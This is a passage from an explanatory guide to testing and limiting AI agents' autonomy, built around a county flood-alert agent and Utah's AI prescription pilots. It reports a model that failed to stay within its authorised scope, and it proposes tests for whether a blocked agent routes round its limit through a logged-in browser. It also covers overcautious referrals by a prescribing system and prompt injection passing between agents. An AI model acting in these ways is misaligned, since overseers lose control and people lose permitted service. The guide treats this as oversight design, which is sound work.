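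| Remedy | How it works | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval after sensitive reading | Once the agent has opened the list, each outside email needs approval | Many harmless requests. If the agent opens the list in 40 of 100 sessions and then sends one email in 25 of those, the officer gets 25 extra requests |
| Separate agents | One agent reads the list, and another sends the email | The county must restrict what they tell each other, or the details can pass through the second agent |
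| Withholding the data | The agent sees only household numbers, and the bus service looks up the addresses | The agent can't notice a wrong address |

The county's envelope withholds the data from the agent, which is the strongest of these remedies because the agent can't leak data it never receives. But the county also wanted an agent to correct addresses on the list, so it has to give that job to another agent with no outside contacts.

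If the county uses separate agents, IMDA suggests making them communicate in a fixed format instead of free text. The first agent could then send only a zone and a number of buses. The fixed format also makes it harder for a malicious instruction in an outside email to spread from one agent to the next. However, it can leave out useful context, since the second agent can't explain why one bus needs a wheelchair lift unless the format has a field for it.

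Narrow access also limits how much an agent can help. Stability Solutions, which builds blockchain software, gives its 26 internal agents as much of the company's information as possible. The system can therefore alert engineers that a planned upgrade would clash with a marketing campaign. An agent with access only to the engineering files couldn't do that. The company gave its agent for outsiders a separate, limited set of data, and employees vet outsiders' messages before they reach it. The internal agents select that data, so this limit depends partly on how well they choose it.

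Nobody can check every combination in advance. Ten permitted actions allow 100,000 sequences of five steps. A more practical approach is to list forbidden results, such as "no medical detail leaves the county", and look for every route to one. IMDA recommends a similar exercise for security, in which staff map how untrusted data could move through all the connected workflows.

Cuneo and colleagues ask the organisation to judge the whole envelope, including the order of actions and the total amount at stake, but give no procedure for finding dangerous sequences. Shajari leaves harmful combinations across several agents to future work. So an organisation with many agents can block the combinations it has thought of, but neither design is guaranteed to find the rest.

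### How permissions widen

An organisation can also lose control of an agent's permissions gradually, through small changes that each save someone time. In Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, for example, approval to change files ends with the session, but approval to run a command lasts for the project or command. A developer might approve a command that downloads documentation, and a later command of the same form might also write a file to the computer. CodeBuddy can require new approval if the later command looks suspicious, but the limit then depends on whether the software detects the risk.

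Tencent also lets users and organisations relax the default permissions for lower-risk projects. This is sensible for a prototype with no access to real systems. If the team later connects the prototype to live customer data, the relaxed permissions may remain even though the project is no longer low-risk.

A permission can widen without anybody changing its wording. If the envelope lets the county's agent email the dam operator, and a software update adds the ability to attach files, the same permission now covers sending documents. Under Shajari's approach, an agent that gains an ability doesn't gain authority beyond its ceiling, but this helps only if the ceiling is specific enough to exclude attachments. The county could record which version of each tool it approved and review the envelope after every update. The reviews take staff time and could delay an urgent security fix.

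An agent can also get too much access through the account it uses. IMDA's rule of thumb is that people shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. This stops a temporary clerk from opening the household list to the agent. But the emergency director can see almost everything, and an agent that works through his account may be able to as well. The agent should therefore have its own account, with a named person responsible for it. IMDA also recommends a central register of agents and their permissions, so that the organisation can find and remove accounts it no longer needs.

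Expiry dates limit how long a carelessly granted permission lasts, but renewals take staff time. If the county's agents hold 40 permissions and each expires monthly, staff have 480 renewals a year and may start approving them unread, as people do with other repeated approvals. Quarterly expiry reduces that to 160. Cancelling unused permissions would save more time, but it would be a mistake here because the permission to send flood alerts would be one of the first cancelled after two dry years. The county could instead renew that permission each spring, when the flood committee meets.

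Cuneo and colleagues let an organisation narrow an agent's permissions as a protective response but require a new decision to widen them. The county can use Shajari's test to tell whether a change widens the envelope. Under that test, one envelope is no wider than another only if it is no more permissive on any item. Suppose a manager proposes to reduce the limit from three zones to two and extend the agent's shift from eight hours to 24. The new envelope would permit an alert in the twentieth hour that the old one would have blocked, so the change needs a new decision even if the manager describes it as a tightening.

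The rule is hardest to keep in an emergency, when the county may need to widen the envelope within minutes. If the dam begins to fail, a limit of three zones in six hours is far too low. The committee can prepare by approving in advance a second, wider envelope that two people can switch on and that ends after four hours. Staff may come to use it on ordinary nights because it interrupts them less, so the county should log each use and have the director explain it to the committee. The committee can then raise the ordinary limit if it proves too low.

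## Testing the chosen level before deployment

The county's envelope now sets what the agent may do, but nobody has yet tested the agent, its limits and the staff together. Suppose each part has passed its own test. The agent picks the right zones in 95% of old storms, the alert service rejects every message without a code, and the duty officer catches four out of five wrong drafts when she has 20 minutes for each. On a real night, six drafts may reach her in half an hour, which leaves five minutes for each, and no test has measured how many wrong drafts she catches at that pace. The county therefore has to test the whole arrangement with the staff and the pace it will have in actual use.

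It can start with the methods that expose nobody to a mistake.

| Method | What happens | Who could suffer from a mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code inspection | People read the agent's code and settings without running it | Nobody |
| Assisted evaluation | The agent does test tasks while a person stands by to help | Nobody, if the agent can't reach real services |
| Shadow trial | The agent produces outputs on live cases, but nobody acts on them | Nobody, if the agent can't reach real services |
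| Exercise | The real staff use the agent in an invented emergency | Residents, if a drill message gets out |
| Staged release | The agent does real work, at first with every action checked | The people it serves |

### Reading the code

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, inspected ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for AI agents. They rated each application's autonomy as lower, middle or higher on five attributes. Two attributes, the actions the agent can take and the environment it runs in, concern its impact. The other three concern oversight: how freely agents interact with one another, whether they consult a person, and whether a person can see what they are doing.

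Some of the ratings depend on a single setting. An AutoGen developer can set an agent to consult a person always, never, or only about when to stop. Seven of the ten applications got the highest autonomy rating on this attribute. Eight got the highest rating for actions because they could run any code.

An agent's settings can mislead an inspector. An agent set to always consult a person may still continue after a delay if the developer has given it an automatic reply. The person then has something closer to a veto than an approval gate. An agent can also consult its user reliably while other agents behind it work without asking anyone.

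Three researchers rated every application, and Cihon and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.64 overall and 0.65 for consulting a person, but only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add their own tools. Unfortunately, the county most needs to know which actions the agent can take. An inspection is a cheap way to reject a product that never asks for approval, but the county shouldn't accept a product based on an inspection alone. It could have the vendor list every tool, then try each one on an isolated computer.

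### How much help the agent needs

Code also can't show how an agent and a person work together. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation," which can show this by adding human help until the agent reaches a set success rate. The first round allows no help, as at level 5, and each later round moves down one level while the person logs what she does. Five rounds are expensive, so the evaluator may start at the expected level and move up or down from there.

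Here are some invented results for the county's agent on 200 old storms.

| The person's part | Storms with the right zones |
| --- | --- |
| None (level 5) | 164 (82%) |
| Approves or rejects (level 4) | 182 (91%) |
| Advises on gauges and roads (level 3) | 192 (96%) |

The agent is at level 3 with a pass mark of 95%, but at level 4 with a pass mark of 90%. The council should set the mark before anyone sees the results, so that a manager who wants level 4 can't choose the mark that gives it.

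The procedure stops at the first round that reaches the mark, which makes sense only if more help never does harm. Reviewers sometimes make good outputs worse, so the county should run the neighbouring rounds too. Feng and colleagues also allow another AI system to play the user. This is cheaper, but a simulated officer doesn't get tired during a night shift as a real one can, so the county needs its own officers for at least the final rounds.

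The county also has to know what the agent does when a limit blocks it. A tester could have the alert service refuse a valid code, then watch whether the agent reports the problem or looks for a browser where someone is still logged in. If the agent sends the alert through that browser, it fails the test, even if the alert is correct.

### What a benchmark score leaves out

A vendor may offer a benchmark result in place of these tests. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks a model can complete at a given reliability, where length is the time a skilled person would need. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, could complete tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% reliability. At 80% reliability, that length fell by about nine-tenths, to 27 minutes.

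METR gets such figures by fitting a curve to successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. If the same curve held at higher reliability levels, the model would reach 95% reliability only on tasks of up to about two minutes. This extrapolates well beyond the two published figures, so the exact number is unreliable. Newer models can do much longer tasks, but a buyer still needs to know how reliable the model is at the quoted length, because an agent that prepares the right evacuation only half the time would be of little use to the county.

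An average success rate also doesn't show which tasks fail or how serious the failures are. Two agents can both succeed on 95% of tasks even if one fails by making spelling mistakes and the other by leaving out the care home.

### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose the agent goes through *n* test cases without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

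*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*.

With any higher failure rate, a clean run would happen less than one time in 20.

| Cases without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | About 5% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the county would then need some 4,700 cases to support a rate of 0.1%.

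The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) has teams score the likelihood of each risk from 1 to 5, and the lowest score covers anything below 5%. Sixty test cases without an error would be enough for that score. But an agent that sends one wrong alert in 25 would get the same score as an agent that sends one in 10,000, so the county needs a finer scale for anything it can't undo.

The formula works only if the cases are independent and representative. Three thousand forecasts from six floods are closer to six independent cases than to 3,000, because a burned hillside or a broken gauge would spoil every forecast in the same flood. Six floods without a failure leave an upper bound of 39% on the failure rate. Forecasts from 3,000 quiet nights would provide almost no evidence of how the system performs during floods.

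If the county has 20 serious storms a year, it would need 150 years to collect 3,000 of them, so it can't show by counting that wrong alerts are as rare as one in a thousand. That is a reason to keep the approval gate on alerts when there is time to use it, and to rely on enforced limits when there isn't. The agent makes 2,000 address corrections a night, so the county could collect a good sample of those in a week.

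### Shadow trials and exercises

The county could run the agent in a shadow trial for a whole wet season, while the duty officer works as before without seeing its drafts. A planner would then compare the agent's zones and the officer's with the actual flooding. This would give the county error rates for both on the same nights, which it needs to judge whether review will help.

An agent is harder to run in shadow than a fixed forecast, because it acts while it gathers information. If the county blocks its emails to the dam operator, the agent gets no answers and may take steps it wouldn't take in real use. A planner could phone the operator with the agent's questions and type in the replies. This would take her time, but the agent would have the same information as in real use.

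The county can add cases by replaying old storms, but it has to give the agent only what people knew at each hour. Even then, a language model's training data may include accounts of a famous flood. Invented storms, or storms that happened after the model was trained, avoid this problem.

Nobody acts on the drafts in a shadow trial, so it can't show how people respond to them. To find that out, the county needs to run exercises with the officers, the committee and the operations centre that include planted errors. An officer who catches all ten planted errors could still, by the formula above, be missing up to 26% of such errors. If she catches eight, the 95% confidence interval for her catch rate runs from about 44% to 97%.

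If half the drafts in an exercise are wrong, the officer will read them more suspiciously than on an ordinary night. Planting errors in only 5% is more realistic, but then testing her on 20 errors takes 400 drafts, or about 33 hours of review at five minutes each. The county could spread the drafts over a season and mix them into her routine practice.

The committee and the centre need different exercises. The committee could vote on a rule whose supporting summary leaves out a past flood, while the full records are available to anyone who asks. In the centre, the organisers could plant the error just before a shift change and see whether the next shift inherits it. They could also sign the logistics chief out and check that the agent loses its permission to reserve buses. In another test, they could time how long the planning chief takes to cut the agent off. One failure is enough to reject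 an enforced limit, because the county is relying on it to work every time.

The organisers should disconnect the real alert service and tell everyone it is a drill, to avoid repeating Hawaii's false missile alert.

### Staged release in Utah

The first real cases will differ from even a good exercise. In a staged release, people check every action at first and reduce the checks as evidence builds up. Utah is trying this with prescriptions, and has set aside some licensing rules so that an AI system from the company Doctronic can renew those that a licensed professional has already written. The system checks the patient's identity and prescription record, asks about side effects and other medicines, and either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor.

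The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026), signed in October 2025, sets out three stages of review. Two later pilots use the same pattern. In one, Legion Health also renews prescriptions (Utah Department of Commerce), and in the other, Nolla Health's system chooses a first treatment for acne (HealthDay, *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State*, 2026).

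| Pilot | Doctors check before the pharmacy receives it | Doctors check afterwards | Later checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctronic, as signed | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% each month |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests, with over 98% agreement | Next 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement | A random sample each month |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly | At least 10% each month |

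Doctronic's system may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* put the number of permitted drugs at 190. The first stage covered 250 patients in total, little more than one per drug, so the system could have completed it with almost no record on some drugs. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. The state also removed butalbital, a headache medicine, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the permitted drugs.

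TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the pilot's results after five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It referred the other 28% to a doctor, and doctors judged 31% of those referrals overly cautious. At these rates, out of 1,000 requests, doctors would agree with about 655 renewals and want more information, such as a laboratory result, before approving about 65 others. They would consider about 87 of the 280 referrals unnecessary.

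Not all of those 65 renewals are mistakes. Slides from the State of Utah report that doctors agreed with the system as often as with each other, and that the disagreements generally involved mild risks. If so, a human doctor might also fail Legion Health's 98% mark, and the easiest way for a company to pass it could be to choose reviewers who rarely object. Agreement is convenient to measure, but it can't replace counting the patients who were harmed or nearly harmed.

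The doctors also judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered. If the system never asked about a medicine the patient had started last week, the doctor reviewing the renewal would see nothing wrong. A second doctor could interview a sample of the patients without seeing the system's questions or recommendation. Doctronic's application cited a study of 500 urgent-care cases in which the system's treatment plans matched the clinicians' 99.2% of the time. Urgent care and renewals are different tasks, so the agreement rate for one does not predict the rate for the other.

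Even with a numerical pass mark, a system can pass or fail by luck. A pass mark of over 98% agreement on 250 requests allows at most four disagreements. A system whose true agreement rate is 97% would pass about one time in eight, and one whose true rate is 99% would fail about one time in nine. This is tolerable in the first stage because another thousand reviewed cases follow, but those reviews happen after the drugs have reached the patients.

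For its acne pilot, Utah requires at least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops", the conditions that must block a prescription, such as pregnancy. For testing hard stops, the number of patients who have one matters more than the total number of patients. If 20 of the first 500 patients had one and the system blocked all 20 prescriptions, it could still be missing up to 14% of such cases. Testers could add invented patients with these conditions.

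The monthly samples are poor at catching rare errors. Suppose one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous and the system handles 1,000 a month. A 5% sample would find one dangerous renewal every 20 months on average, and by then about 20 patients would have received one. After the first two stages, the state would depend largely on pharmacists and patients to notice such cases.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit yet. Outside testers had found ways a hostile user might misuse the system, though the office thought typical users were unlikely to come to harm. In July, Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. But as of October, a doctor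 still had to approve every recommendation, according to *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Origo. The pilot has therefore not yet produced evidence about how the system performs when it renews prescriptions without a doctor's approval.

### An eye test without a reviewer

The FDA allowed an earlier medical system to act without a reviewer from the start, based on a trial. In April 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous system in the United States to screen for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The software examines photographs of the retina, which no clinician has to interpret, and either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in a year.

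*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested such a system at ten primary care sites. Clinic staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures after a short training course. Specialists at a separate reading centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes, which provided a better standard for judging the system than whether one doctor agreed with it.

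Among 819 people with complete results, the system detected 87.2% of those who had more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. The targets, fixed beforehand, were 85% and 82.5%. The 95% confidence interval for detection was 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true rate could be below the 85% target.

If 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, then at these rates the system detects 87 of them, misses about 13, and refers about 84 healthy people to a specialist. An unnecessary referral takes up a healthy person's afternoon. A missed diagnosis is worse because the patient may wait a year for the next test, but the disease usually progresses slowly enough for that test to help. The same detection rate would be poor for a flood evacuation alert, because a later test would come too late to help people evacuate.

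The trial is old, and its software is far simpler than an AI agent. Its design is still a good model because it tested the software, the camera and inexperienced staff together, in the clinics where they would work. The county can test against what the river actually does, which is an equally independent standard, but it has to wait for the water to rise.

### Who has to sign off

Somebody then has to decide whether the results are good enough. Feng and colleagues propose that the developer prepare an autonomy case, an argument, with evidence, that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. An outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit organisation, would test the agent privately. If the evidence supported the developer's argument, the body would issue a certificate stating the highest level at which the agent may run, given its model, tools and environment.

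The January 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons outside certain exempt categories. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. Among other things, they must be satisfied that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and that realistic tests support the weapon's use. The deputy secretary may waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

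A certificate would show that the agent stays at level 4, for example, but not whether level 4 is acceptable for evacuating a valley. The senior officials can judge whether a use is acceptable because they are accountable for it. But they also belong to the organisation that wants the weapon, and a waiver is most tempting when there has been the least time to test. The certificate is still a proposal, so nobody knows how well outside bodies would certify agents.

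The county could use both ideas by having an outside evaluator report on how the agent behaves and having the emergency director sign for its use, once before the county buys the agent and again before anyone switches it on. Utah involved the relevant experts late in its Doctronic pilot. Perrone reports that the head of the medical licensing board learned of the pilot from the news, and that 11 board members asked the state to halt it. The state replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a doctor was reviewing every refill, which was true of the first stage but didn't address the later ones. Nolla Health, by contrast, met the board before it was approved, and a physician the board chose will oversee the reviews.

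A sign-off is useful only if it can be refused. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users had authorised, according to the Reuters article *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), which cited the *Wall Street Journal*. The article doesn't give enough detail to judge how often or how badly the model overstepped. But OpenAI treated staying within scope as a separate condition of release, which a high score on useful work could not offset. The county should treat staying within its envelope the same way.

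### When to test again or lower the level

A test result applies to the version, the conditions and the people that the county tested. Under Feng and colleagues' proposal, a new tool or environment would invalidate the certificate until the developer renewed it, though minor changes would go through a quicker procedure. The UK government suggests reassessing risks when a team updates the underlying model. Directive 3000.09 requires a new review of an approved weapon if its algorithms, missions or intended environment change substantially.

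| What happens | What the county should do |
| --- | --- |
| The vendor updates the model or adds a tool | Inspect the settings again and replay the old storms before the update goes live |
| Conditions change, such as a fire upstream or a moved gauge | Repeat the forecast tests and review the alert trigger |
| The night shift shrinks, or requests arrive faster | Repeat the exercise with planted errors |
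| Failures pass a number set in advance | Restore approval for that type of action until somebody finds the cause |
| The agent acts outside its envelope, or one failure does serious harm | Restore approval for every action the same day |

Utah's acne pilot has a rule like the one in the last row. The company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to reviewing every prescription before it goes out. The county should have its prewritten alerts ready before it goes back to reviewing every flood alert.

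Choosing the number in the fourth row involves a trade-off. Suppose tests support a failure rate of 1% for bus reservations, and the county looks at each batch of 100. If it restores approval after two failures, it will raise a false alarm in about 26% of batches even when nothing has changed. If it waits for four, false alarms fall to about 2%, but a real decline takes longer to detect. Two is the better choice if restoring approval takes the logistics chief a few minutes, and four is better if it would stop the buses.

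Frequent updates make this harder because clean cases from an old version are weaker evidence about a new one. If the vendor updates the model every three months and the county collects 500 cases in that time, even a record with no failures can't show that a version's failure rate is below about 0.6%. The county could retest in the dry months and require the vendor to keep one version unchanged through the wet season, except for urgent security fixes.
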